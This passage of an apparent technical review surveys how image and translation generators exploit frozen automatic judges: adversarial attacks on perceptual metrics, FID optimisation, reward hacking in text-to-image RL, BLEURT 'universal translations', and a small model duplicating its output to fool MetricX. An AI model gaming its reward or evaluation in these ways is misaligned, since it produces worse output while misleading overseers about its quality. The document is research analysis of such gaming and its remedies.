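| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 66% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | almost 100% | 31% |

DISTS compares structure and texture in a network's features, and WaDIQaM-FR is a network that predicts quality ratings. LPIPS with AlexNet was the most accurate of the six metrics before the attack, so agreement with people did not predict robustness. The attack's success rates also depend on how evenly people had split between the two images. On 256-by-256 images where more than 85% of people had preferred the same one, the gradient attack overturned 73% of LPIPS's correct judgments but only 4% of DISTS's.

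Ghildyal and Liu relied on pixel error and their own inspection to check the edited patches, rather than asking new participants to look at them. That is reasonable for the gradient attack, which typically changed LPIPS's patches by little more than one brightness level, but less convincing for the one-pixel attack, because the patches are so small.

Some of the edits also worked on metrics that the attacker had never queried. The researchers took 2,726 patches that they had warped slightly to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, then altered them further with 20 gradient steps against the same metric. These patches overturned 43% of the correct judgments of LPIPS with VGG, 33% of those of DISTS and 12% of those of squared error. So a held-out judge built on similar features is a weak check against such edits.

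### Harmless changes and hidden damage

These attacks worsen the score through changes people don't notice. Such oversensitivity can waste training effort, but only the opposite error, a blind spot for flaws people do notice, lets a generator's output get worse without penalty.

The two errors are connected, though. Ghildyal and Liu also ran their attack in reverse, adding an invisible pattern to the patch that both people and LPIPS had ranked further from the original. In 59.9% of cases LPIPS then ranked that patch closer, so the pattern had offset the penalty for distortions that were still as visible as before.

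Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions, and engineers use the similarity between two images' CLIP feature vectors as a perceptual metric. The researchers started with a plain grey image and followed the gradient to make its features as similar as possible to those of a photograph. This produced noise with no recognisable content.

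Metrics can also have blind spots that don't involve noise. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) trained a small network to alter images before JPEG compression so that the compressed images would score better. Standard JPEG has no usable gradient, so they trained the network through a differentiable approximation and then tested it with standard JPEG. At a low JPEG quality setting, the alterations improved LPIPS scores by 19% on average and DISTS scores by 6%.

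They then showed 531 people several pairs of images, each pair consisting of an ordinary compressed image and one that the network had altered before compression, and asked which was better. LPIPS rated the altered image better in 90.0% of cases, while people chose it in 32.2%. For DISTS, the figures were 73.8% and 22.4%. The gap was widest for VIF, an older formula that estimates how much of the original's information survives, at 76.3% and 1.3%. These numbers come from a small selection of images, and almost a third of the votes in the LPIPS test went to the altered version, so the damage there was probably not always obvious.

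Squared error and SSIM detected these attacks best, because their scores tended to get worse as the targeted metric's score improved. DISTS did not detect the alterations aimed at LPIPS, possibly because the two metrics have a similar structure. Siniukov and colleagues point out that squared error and SSIM match human judgments too poorly to replace the newer metrics, but they can be useful as held-out judges because they work differently. Researchers have found weaknesses in other automatic scores too, such as a click that produces a misleading PESQ score and a noise pattern that lowers FID, a distance between sets of images.

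### Swapping words to lower a translation's score

An attacker cannot change a word gradually by following a gradient, so attacks on text metrics search by trial and error. In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin (2023) started with about 19,000 German-to-English machine translations and tried to lower their scores on BLEURT, COMET and BERTScore. BERTScore compares the words of two sentences using a language network's features and uses no human ratings. An attack succeeded if a few edits lowered the score by more than one standard deviation while keeping the sentence about as fluent, as measured by a language model.

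One method used a language model to replace, insert or merge words. It succeeded on more than 98% of translations for BERTScore and BLEURT, but only about 21% for COMET. COMET was more vulnerable to word deletion, which succeeded on at least half of the translations. Misspellings and other character changes succeeded at most 18% of the time against any of the three metrics.

A lower score may be correct, since changing a word often changes the meaning. Huang and Baldwin therefore collected human ratings for 2,800 translations before and after editing. In a sentence about having only a large pot and no oven, the attack replaced "pot" with "casserole", which lowered COMET's score by 2.44 standard deviations and the human rating by 0.95. People also rated the edited translations lower, but the metric's penalty was significantly larger than theirs in 25 of 36 combinations of metric, year and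 method. The mismatch was worst for the good translations of 2022, where the more sophisticated word attacks reduced COMET's correlation with human ratings by more than 0.4. Huang and Baldwin suggest that BLEURT and COMET, which were trained on earlier years' data, cannot easily handle small changes to better translations.

For a generator, this mostly means excessive penalties for small errors. Huang and Baldwin contrast this with the overestimated scores that other researchers obtained by training translation systems directly on such metrics. In some cases, that training led to "universal translations", fixed sentences that score well whatever the source.

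### Retraining judges on attacked examples

A natural defence is to put attacked images into the judge's own training. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, did this for LPIPS. For an original $a$, two distorted versions $b$ and $c$, and the recorded human preference $h$, they solved

$$\min_{w,\phi}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\left[g_\phi\left(d_w(a,b+\delta),\,d_w(a,c)\right),\,h\right].$$

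The inner maximisation finds the small change $\delta$ that most worsens the metric's prediction of people's choice, and the outer minimisation adjusts the metric to predict that choice correctly despite $\delta$. $d_w$ is the LPIPS distance with feature weights $w$, $g_\phi$ is the auxiliary network used to fit those weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error. The underlying recognition network again stays fixed.

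The gains were modest. On images from small neural networks, attacking one of the two distorted versions reduced ordinary LPIPS's agreement with people from 83.5% to 70.0%, and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to 75.2%. Under this attack, R-LPIPS did better than LPIPS in five of the six distortion categories and slightly worse in colourisation. Without an attack, it scored 3.6 percentage points below LPIPS on traditional distortions such as blur and noise, and lost almost nothing elsewhere.

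In a later, harsher test, Croce and colleagues used up to 100 steps to attack the original image in each comparison from NIGHTS, a set of human similarity judgments about synthetic images that differ in things like pose and shape. R-LPIPS's agreement with people fell from 71.6% to 16.2%, where guessing would give 50%. DreamSim, a newer metric fitted to NIGHTS, fell from 96.2% to 0.5%. But a version of CLIP whose whole image network was trained on attacked photographs fell only from 92.3% to 81.9%. Even before any attack, it agreed with people more often than ordinary CLIP, which scored 87.2%. Retraining only the feature weights, as R-LPIPS does, probably leaves most of the underlying network's weaknesses in place. Croce and colleagues suspect that training on attacked images favours features related to shape and content, which people also rely on. When they repeated the grey-image experiment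 with a robust version of CLIP, the photograph was recognisable in the reconstructions.

Metrics that output a quality score pose an additional problem because an attack can change the correct score. An attacked picture of a cat still shows a cat, but as Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024) explain in *Guardians of Image Quality*, it may look slightly worse than the original, and nobody has rated it. Collecting new ratings for every training step is impractical. One can instead lower the original's rating according to SSIM or LPIPS, but the attack may fool those metrics too.

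*BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) avoids relabelling by leaving half of each training batch clean. The metric learns to keep each attacked image's score between the scores of the clean images with the nearest human ratings. Suppose that on a ten-point scale the clean scores are within 0.1 of their ratings, the nearest clean images' ratings are within 0.25 of the attacked image's rating, and the attacked image's score is at most 0.1 outside the range of their scores. That score can then be off by at most $0.1+0.25+0.1=0.45$. This bound applies only to images in the batch, not to new kinds of attack, so the researchers also tested attacks they had not used in training.

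The researchers measured how well each metric's ranking of images matched the ranking by human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The strongest attack reduced LPIPS from 0.893 to 0.239 and R-LPIPS from 0.858 to 0.266. LPIPS retrained with clean images in every batch fell from 0.860 to 0.532. The researchers' own metric, with the same training, did best but fell from 0.941 to 0.597. That is real progress, but a metric that scores 0.597 under attack would still be unreliable for ranking images optimised against it.

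Metrics that score an image without a reference are even more vulnerable than those that use one, according to Gushchin, Abud and colleagues. The published version of their paper, *Guardians of Image Quality* (2025), compares 30 defences against 14 attacks on nine no-reference metrics. MSU G&M Lab's *MSU Metrics Robustness Benchmark* (2023) has grown to more than 40 metrics of both kinds. Some researchers now avoid relying on any single score. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026), for example, reports nine measures of image quality because optimisation can exploit each one individually.

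### From an attack to a trained generator

Ordinary training may never find the flaws that these attacks expose. An attacker can design a new pattern for every image, while a generator has to produce all its outputs with one set of weights. Training often combines several losses, so a squared-error term or a discriminator may penalise a pattern that LPIPS rewards. Under reinforcement learning, a generator has to find the flaw by trial and error, without the judge's gradient.

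Siniukov and colleagues' network comes closest to bridging this gap. It had only 32,707 weights and applied the same learned alteration to every image, yet in one test it improved the LPIPS score of 97.8% of images it had not trained on. But they built it to improve the metric's score and gave it finished photographs, which leave far less room for improving quality than an untrained generator's output does.

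A failed attack does not show that a judge is safe to train against. Most of these studies allow only tiny changes, and the defences learn to resist changes of that size. A generator has no such limit, and a judge that ignores invisible noise may still give a high score to a large, visible fault.

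## Training experiments with frozen image judges

Researchers who train generators against frozen image judges find large visible faults, and the kind of fault tends to differ from judge to judge. *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) provides the broadest early evidence, from image restoration.

### Eleven similarity measures as training losses

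Ding and colleagues first tested 17 measures of how far an image is from an original. Starting from random noise or a JPEG-compressed copy of a photograph, they changed the image step by step to reduce its measured distance from the photograph. The score improved substantially for every measure. Optimizing with some measures, including DISTS and MS-SSIM (a version of SSIM that works at several scales), recovered the photograph. With many others, the result looked worse than the compressed copy it started from. Those measures map many different images to the same internal representation, so an image can score perfectly without matching the original.

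The researchers used eleven of the measures in the main experiment. For each one, they trained four networks: one to remove noise, one to remove blur, one to enlarge images fourfold and one to compress them. They first trained all 44 networks to minimise the mean absolute error, the average difference between pixel values, and then trained each network on its assigned measure. Twenty-five people compared the results in pairs on 20 test images, with the original alongside and no time limit.

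Mean absolute error and MS-SSIM gave the best results for noise removal, and LPIPS and DISTS did best on the other three tasks. Noise removal calls for a smooth image, while the other tasks require the network to fill in fine detail that the input has lost. LPIPS and DISTS respond to texture, which helps with filling in detail, but networks trained with them to remove noise sometimes left texture-like specks in smooth areas.

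A measure's accuracy at predicting human ratings was a poor guide to its usefulness as a loss. VSI, a hand-written formula that gives more weight to eye-catching regions, had a rank correlation of 0.889 with the human ratings in TID2013, a standard set of 3,000 distorted images. LPIPS had a correlation of only 0.670, yet it was the better loss on three of the four tasks. MS-SSIM predicts ratings far better than mean absolute error does, but its advantage as a loss was not statistically significant on any task. Many of the newer measures were worse losses than mean absolute error.

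The reason is probably that rating datasets contain familiar damage such as noise and compression, while training produces new kinds. Training on VSI and two other measures that rely on the strength of local edges led to ringing (ripples beside edges). MAD, which compares simple statistics of filtered images, led to white dots. VIF, the measure with the widest gap between score and human choice in Siniukov and colleagues' attack, led to exaggerated contrast. The training did optimize the measures. In 43 of 44 cases, the network trained on a measure got the best average score on that measure. For the three tasks other than noise removal, the researchers also correlated each measure's ranking of the eleven networks with people's ranking. The correlations were between 0.78 and 0.89 for LPIPS and DISTS, and no higher than 0.60 for any other measure.

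Ding and colleagues also checked whether a discriminator could rate individual images. Its output had a rank correlation of only 0.366 with human ratings on another standard dataset, which supports Theis's objection to using discriminators this way.

### Perceptual losses in current image generators

Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives. They learn to recover photographs from noisy copies. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove it, usually over many steps. Many work on a compressed form of the image, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels. Researchers have long used LPIPS to help train that decoder, often together with a discriminator.

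Researchers also apply perceptual losses to generators that output pixels directly. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) trains a one-step generator and evaluates it with FID (defined below), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. With squared error alone, the generator's FID was 9.56. Adding LPIPS reduced it to 5.62, and adding a variant built on ConvNeXt, a newer recognition network, reduced it to 3.53. The perceptual loss can be switched off when the input is very noisy, because the generator's prediction is then too blurry to compare. *CMT* (2025) uses LPIPS to train a fast generator to reproduce a slower one's images, but warns that the loss may add bias when the target is the generator's own changing output.

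A pixel error usually accompanies the perceptual loss. In *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation*, Agarwal, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of leaving it out. They trained text-to-image generators with 1.1 billion weights on 100 million captioned images. Their score works like FID but uses features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images.

| Feature network used in the loss | Distance without pixel error | Distance with pixel error |
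|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.84 |
| LPIPS | 158.45 | 48.65 |
| DINOv2 | 3,124.01 | 47.88 |
| SigLIP 2 | 3,161.15 | 52.55 |
| LILIE | 55.78 | 53.01 |

SigLIP 2 is a network that matches images with text. The researchers trained their own network, LILIE, so that a language model could still caption an image after they added noise to its features. LILIE is also invertible, meaning no two images have the same features, so only an exact copy of the target has zero loss. Measures with this property also passed Ding and colleagues' recovery test. The other networks discard information, and a pixel error seems to supply enough of what is missing. Invertibility alone does not explain LILIE's gains, because with a smaller generator, a version of LILIE trained on random captions gave no improvement over pixel error.

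These figures involve no human ratings. DINOv2 also supplies the features for the evaluation, which gives it an advantage, so it is more surprising that the generator trained on DINOv2 alone collapsed.

### The Fréchet distance

FID applies a general formula, the Fréchet distance, which compares two sets of images as a whole. A network turns each image into a list of features. Let $\mu_r$ be the average feature vector of the real images and $\Sigma_r$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Let $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ be the same quantities for the generated images. The distance is

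$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, is the version that uses 2,048 features from Inception-v3, an older recognition network. If both sets of features followed normal distributions, the formula would give the least average squared distance needed to move one set onto the other, a squared form of the Wasserstein distance.

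With one feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real data are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator outputs only +1 or -1, with equal chance. Its mean is $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-1)=0$ and its variance is $\tfrac12(1)^2+\tfrac12(-1)^2=1$, so the distance is

$$(0-0)^2+(1-1)^2=0.$$

This is a perfect score, even though the generator has only two outputs and neither would appear exactly in the real data. A generator that reproduced the whole bell curve but shifted it by 0.1 would score worse, at 0.01. Without assuming normality, the smallest average squared distance is $2-2\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.40$ for the two-valued generator and still 0.01 for the shifted one.

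FID is much harder to satisfy, because it compares 2,048 averages and about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances. But it doesn't measure any other property of the features' distribution, or anything in the images that the features don't record.

### Training directly on FID

For years, researchers used FID almost entirely for evaluation. A reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images, far more than most engineers can backpropagate through at once. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, got around this with a method they call FD-loss, which keeps running averages of the generated images' statistics. At each step, the generator produces a batch of 1,024 images, and the average feature vector becomes

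$$\mu_g=0.999\,\mu_g^{\text{old}}+0.001\,\mu_{\text{batch}}.$$

A similar update tracks the products of features, which give the covariance. The old averages are treated as constants, so the gradient flows only through the current batch, although the distance also reflects many earlier batches. The feature network stays frozen, and the real images' statistics need to be computed only once. Training with the running averages improved a small one-step generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.81, whereas using only the current batch for the statistics worsened it to 3.84.

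The best one-step generators reached an FID of 0.72. A set of 50,000 real validation photographs scores 1.68 rather than 0 because FID compares it with the training photographs. By this measure, the generated images were closer to the training photographs than the validation photographs were. In a test with 17 participants and 2,929 votes, people preferred the improved generators to the originals, but they preferred real photographs to even the best generator in the test. That generator had been trained on three feature networks at once and had an FID of 0.77.

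Yang and colleagues also trained the small generator against other feature networks, including MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images.

| Features used in FD-loss | FID | Six-network ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| Inception, MAE and SigLIP 2 | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |

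Training on MAE or SigLIP 2 alone made FID worse than at the start, but the researchers judged from sample images that the objects were better formed than those from the generator with the lowest FID. The participants did not test this judgment, since they voted only on generators trained with the three-network combination.

The last column is the measure they proposed in response. For each of six feature networks, it divides the generated images' distance from the training photographs by the validation photographs' distance from them, and then averages the six results:

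$$\mathrm{FDr}^6=\frac16\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{generated},\text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{validation},\text{training})}.$$

Validation photographs score 1 by definition. The strongest generator in the voting test scored 1.89, which fits the participants' preference for real photographs better than its FID does.

The ratio also exposed misleading improvements in FID. When the researchers used Inception features to convert a small multi-step generator to a single step, its FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76 while its ratio rose from 15.65 to 22.48. In a stress test, they raised the learning rate a hundredfold and optimised Inception-based scores. FID ended at 2.09, better than the original generator's 3.31, but the ratio reached 50.66 and the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

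Optimisation can distort a combined measure too. Three of the six networks in the ratio are the ones in Yang and colleagues' preferred training loss, so part of its improvement is what the training directly aimed for. Some of the gain does carry over: for CLIP, which they never trained on, the small generator's ratio fell from 23.30 to 9.81. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models*, found a less uniform pattern. They froze the generator and trained only its decoder, on the same three networks, which lowered the six-network ratio by 34% to 60% in eleven models. But in all three models of one family, VAR, the distance under the held-out ConvNeXt network increased. For the largest it rose from 94.78 to 112.00, while the average ratio fell from 6.79 to 4.26. (AdvFD, a related method, retrains the feature space as well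 and so belongs with the co-trained judges.)

### When better images raise the distance

FID can also rise when individual images get better. When Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image generator, removes noise over more steps, it makes smaller numerical errors. Its images then score higher on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, but their FID against COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, gets worse. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) traced the source of this increase.

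Their method splits the distance much as one splits a walk into its northward and eastward parts. Let $T(x)$ be the point to which the cheapest rearrangement moves a real feature vector $x$. For a direction $w$ of length one, the contribution is

$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^\top(x-T(x))\right)^2\right],$$

and the contributions of any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance. Of the 2,048 directions, one accounted for 24% of the FID at 50 steps and for two thirds of the increase between 15 and 50 steps. By comparing it with directions for 24 photographic concepts, Lee and Kim found that it mainly reflects simplicity of composition, from cluttered scenes to single subjects. With more steps the generated images became simpler on average, moving further from COCO's busy photographs. The label is only approximate, as their separately constructed direction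 for simplicity accounts for about two fifths of the increase.

How FID changes depends on which real photographs the generated images are compared with. More steps worsened FID against COCO and two other varied collections, improved it against two collections of faces, and barely changed it against a set chosen for its beauty. A rise in FID can therefore reflect a real mismatch in content between the generated images and the photographs without implying that any single image looks worse. However, the evidence that the images improved is a learned judge's score, not a human rating.

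The choice of feature network can make a video metric insensitive to a fault that people notice immediately. Lee and Kim distorted real clips by applying either the same distortion to every frame or a newly drawn one to each frame, which makes the clip flicker. With the usual action-recognition features, flicker increased the distance by 41% for the mildest motion blur and by only 7% for the harshest. With features from VideoMAE-v2, a self-supervised video network, flicker increased the distance by at least 177%.

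### Preference models as rewards for text-to-image generators

Text-to-image developers also fine-tune generators on reward model scores. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, on several of these scores while tracking the others.

One of the frozen judges was HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's preferences between images. Training on it first produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, then oversaturated, unrealistic pictures. Scores for matching the prompt fell, and the metrics began to collapse shortly after 1,200 training steps. The researchers also used two rewards for matching the prompt: Grounding DINO, which detects the requested objects, and ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal language model. Both led to simple scenes with the objects in the centre, and scores for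 visual appeal fell.

Training against other preference models produces different artifacts. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the generator sometimes added unrequested people and drifted towards an anime style. The reward and PickScore, a held-out preference model, rose together at first, but PickScore later levelled off or fell. This resembles the one-number example, where training against a frozen judge first helps and then overshoots.

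Combining rewards helps when one penalises a fault that another misses, but a fault that both miss still goes unpenalised. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that rule-based rewards for including the right objects can lead to missing backgrounds very early in training, and that adding HPS restored richer scenes. Hong and colleagues' combination of HPS and Grounding DINO also trained more steadily than either alone. But the colours stayed oversaturated, because most of the gain in the combined score still came from HPS. The generator also continued to produce warped tennis rackets, duplicate limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

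To test whether the judges all fail to penalise artefacts, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were for the same prompt, but only one had artefacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, little better than chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. ImageReward did best among the existing models, with 68% accuracy, counting ties as half correct.

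They then built ArtifactReward, which asks an existing vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images, without retraining the model. ArtifactReward was 80% accurate on the pairs.

Adding ArtifactReward to the training made the images more realistic, according to scores from GPT-4o, the benchmark's judge. For the seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, realism was 0.55 before training, 0.47 after training on HPS alone, and 0.66 after training on HPS and ArtifactReward together. The aesthetic score was 0.65 with HPS alone and 0.58 with both rewards, a difference the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour. The pattern was similar with other rewards. The differences are large, but GPT-4o is also a learned judge, and ArtifactReward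 is frozen, so with longer training the image model might learn to produce faults that ArtifactReward misses.

### Gradients or reinforcement learning

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so the generator received only scores. Since most preference models are differentiable, engineers can also pass the gradient directly to the generator. *OneReward* (2025) describes an early method of this kind, ReFL, which stops removing noise at a random late step, predicts the finished image from there, scores the prediction, and backpropagates through that single step.

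To backpropagate through the whole generation process, the computer has to store or recompute the calculations of every step. Backpropagating through only the last steps saves memory, but the earliest steps, which often determine the layout, then get no signal. Reinforcement learning can handle one step at a time, as *ReDiF* (2025) points out, but its signal is noisier.

According to Hong and colleagues, researchers suggested in 2024 that direct gradients make exploitation more likely because they expose the reward model's weaknesses to the generator. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) offers some support, finding that reward models tend to be unreliable where their scores change sharply. It reduces exploitation by taking gradients from a flattened version of the reward model, whose score is less sensitive to small changes in the image or in the model's weights.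 A decisive test would be to train the same generator both ways until the rewards matched, then ask people which images they preferred.

Withholding the judge's gradient is not enough to prevent distortions, since all those that Hong and colleagues documented arose under reinforcement learning. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes part of the problem to rewarding every noise-removal step in the same way, which encourages repeated structures and reduces variety. *HPSv3++* (2026) points to the frozen judge, whose scores become less accurate as the generator's images move away from the judge's training images. A common remedy is to penalise the generator for moving too far from its original version. According to *GARDO* (2025), this prevents the worst exploitation but often slows learning and limits exploration. The paper also reports that larger reward models are still weak on unfamiliar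 images.

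## Translation metrics as targets: training, selection and public contests

Translation engineers use metrics both to train generators and to choose among finished translations. The worst failures have come from training. The generator usually receives only the metric's scores, so it can't follow the metric's gradient to some strange input. This gives little protection, because translation generators produce some strange sentences anyway.

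### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training lowers the expected loss over a set of candidate translations:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{\hat y\in\mathcal{Y}(x)}P(\hat y\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y,y).$$

Here $x$ is a source sentence, $y$ is its human reference translation, and $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the set of candidate translations. $P$ is the probability that the generator assigns to a candidate, and $\Delta$ is the candidate's loss, for example 1 minus its metric score. There are too many possible translations to sum over, so engineers use the generator to produce a few and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.

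Suppose the generator proposes three candidates for a sentence. The third has nothing to do with the source, but the metric overrates it.

| Candidate | Probability | Metric score | Push from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | 0.6 | 0.80 | +0.012 |
| Clumsy translation | 0.3 | 0.70 | -0.024 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.1 | 0.90 | +0.012 |

The expected loss is $0.6(0.2)+0.3(0.3)+0.1(0.1)=0.22$, so the average score is 0.78. The push on a candidate is the slope of the average score with respect to that candidate's log-probability before rescaling. It equals the candidate's probability times its score minus the average, with the subtraction done first. For the correct translation, this is $0.6\times(0.80-0.78)=0.012$.

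At first, the correct translation and the irrelevant sentence both gain probability at the expense of the clumsy translation. Now suppose training has eliminated the clumsy translation and left the other two with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. The average score has risen to 0.815, which is higher than the correct translation's own score. The correct translation's push is now $0.85\times(0.80-0.815)\approx-0.013$, and the irrelevant sentence's is +0.013. The correct translation then loses probability until the irrelevant sentence replaces it, and the average score rises throughout.

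Training could not have made the irrelevant sentence more likely if the generator had never produced it. A flaw in the metric therefore does the most harm when it inflates the score of text the generator already tends to produce.

### Universal translations

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found a case where the two coincided. They trained translation networks on ordinary parallel text in six directions, between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. They then fine-tuned them on one metric at a time with minimum risk training, using 12 candidates per sentence. The table shows how much several English-to-German scores had changed when the optimised metric peaked.

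| Metric optimised | Its own score | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | -14.8% | -3.0% | +13.4% |
| UniTE | +19.1% | -31.7% | -11.5% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | -100% | -107% | -435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | -100% | -177% | -574% |

UniTE is a learned quality metric built on the same pretrained network as COMET. BARTScore rates a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

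The network trained on BLEURT had mostly stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same German hotel review, which praises the location and staff and includes a garbled word meaning roughly "helphelpful". For another 386, it produced the same review with one capital letter changed. BLEURT scored the review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against the single letter "a", and 0.83 against an English sentence wishing the reader sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such sentences universal translations.

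The network trained on BARTScore failed in a similar way when translating German to English. Its most frequent output, which it gave 141 times, was "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

The collapse on BLEURT took a while. BLEURT peaked after 5,750 updates, and COMET and UniTE rose along with it early in training, so a run stopped then would have looked successful. Optimising BLEURT for translation into English improved COMET and UniTE in all three language pairs, but the other metrics fell sharply when the researchers optimised it for translation out of English.

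Yan and colleagues suggest two causes. The English-German training text contains many hotel reviews, so the network readily produces similar sentences. BLEURT's human ratings come from related text, and its artificial training sentences may have amplified the same bias. They attribute BARTScore's failure to its design, since a metric that equates quality with probability will give high scores to sentences that are easy to generate. When they used a version that measures how probable the reference is given the translation, they found universal suffixes, which can be added to a correct translation without lowering its score.

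Their first remedy was to keep some of the ordinary training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}$ is the minimum risk loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ penalises the network for giving low probability to the words of the reference. The second term therefore discourages the network from producing a hotel review for an unrelated source. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore held steady while the learned metrics improved.

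The second remedy was to optimise two metrics together. To check whether this prevented the collapse, the researchers computed the entropy of the network's outputs, which is highest when every output is different. That maximum is $\log_2 3003\approx11.55$ bits for 3,003 sentences. The reference translations reached it, as did the networks trained on BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET. The network trained on BLEURT alone scored 6.58 bits, equivalent to using only about 96 sentences equally often. Combining BLEURT with COMET also raised COMET by about 14.5%, slightly more than training on COMET alone.

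The result for COMET alone is harder to interpret than the hotel review, which is an obvious failure. BLEU fell by 15%, from 28.4 to about 24. Yan and colleagues think the network may have learned to express the reference's meaning in different words, which BLEU penalises unfairly. That is plausible, though the fall could also come from mistakes that COMET misses. Human ratings would have shown which explanation was right, but the researchers collected none.

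### Holes in MetricX

Engineers now train translation models with the same kind of reinforcement learning that they use for chatbots. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model writes several translations of a sentence, and each one's advantage is

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_k$ is the score of translation $k$ and $G$ is the number of translations. Translations with a positive advantage become more likely. As in minimum risk training, a candidate gains by scoring above the average of its group.

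Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, applied this to languages with few human translations to learn from. Without reference translations, they had to use quality estimation. They chose MetricX, the strongest quality estimation metric in WMT's 2024 evaluation, whose scores run from -25 to 0, with 0 the best. They found it missed several kinds of serious error, which they call holes.

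For one English sentence that the model was supposed to translate into Chinese, MetricX scored three failed outputs within about three points of perfect. A Korean translation got -2.36, an English paraphrase got -3.08, and a Chinese translation that added an invented detail about athletes concentrating on their training got the best score, -2.05.

Another loophole came from MetricX's input format. The metric can also use a reference translation, which engineers append to the source and the translation being scored. When trained on MetricX alone, a very small model, with half a billion weights, learned to write its translation twice in every output. MetricX apparently treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched exactly. Larger models did not repeat their translations.

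Liu and colleagues repaired the reward in two steps. A language detector checks the output first, and a translation in the wrong language receives -25. Otherwise the reward is

$$r=\text{MetricX}+20\cdot\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Here $P$ is the share of the translation's words that match a word in the source, and $R$ is the share of the source's words that match a word in the translation. Another multilingual network finds the matches by comparing its internal features for each word. Suppose a ten-word source and a ten-word translation share nine matched pairs. Then $P=R=0.9$ and the second term is $20\times0.9=18$. If the translation adds five invented words, $P$ falls to $9/15=0.6$, and the term falls by 3.6 points to $20\times0.72=14.4$. This drop should usually outweigh any improvement the added words might bring in the MetricX score.

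The table below shows the effect on LLaMAX, an open translation model with eight billion weights. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that works on word pieces, and xCOMET is a successor to COMET that the researchers kept out of training. They gave outputs in the wrong language the lowest possible xCOMET score. The two right-hand columns cover translation from seven languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili.

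| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | – | – |

When MetricX was the only reward, the model almost stopped producing the requested language. Adding a language check fixed that, but the translations remained too long, and spBLEU ended below its starting point. xCOMET did not penalize the extra length, and scored these translations slightly higher than those from the model trained with the fully repaired reward.

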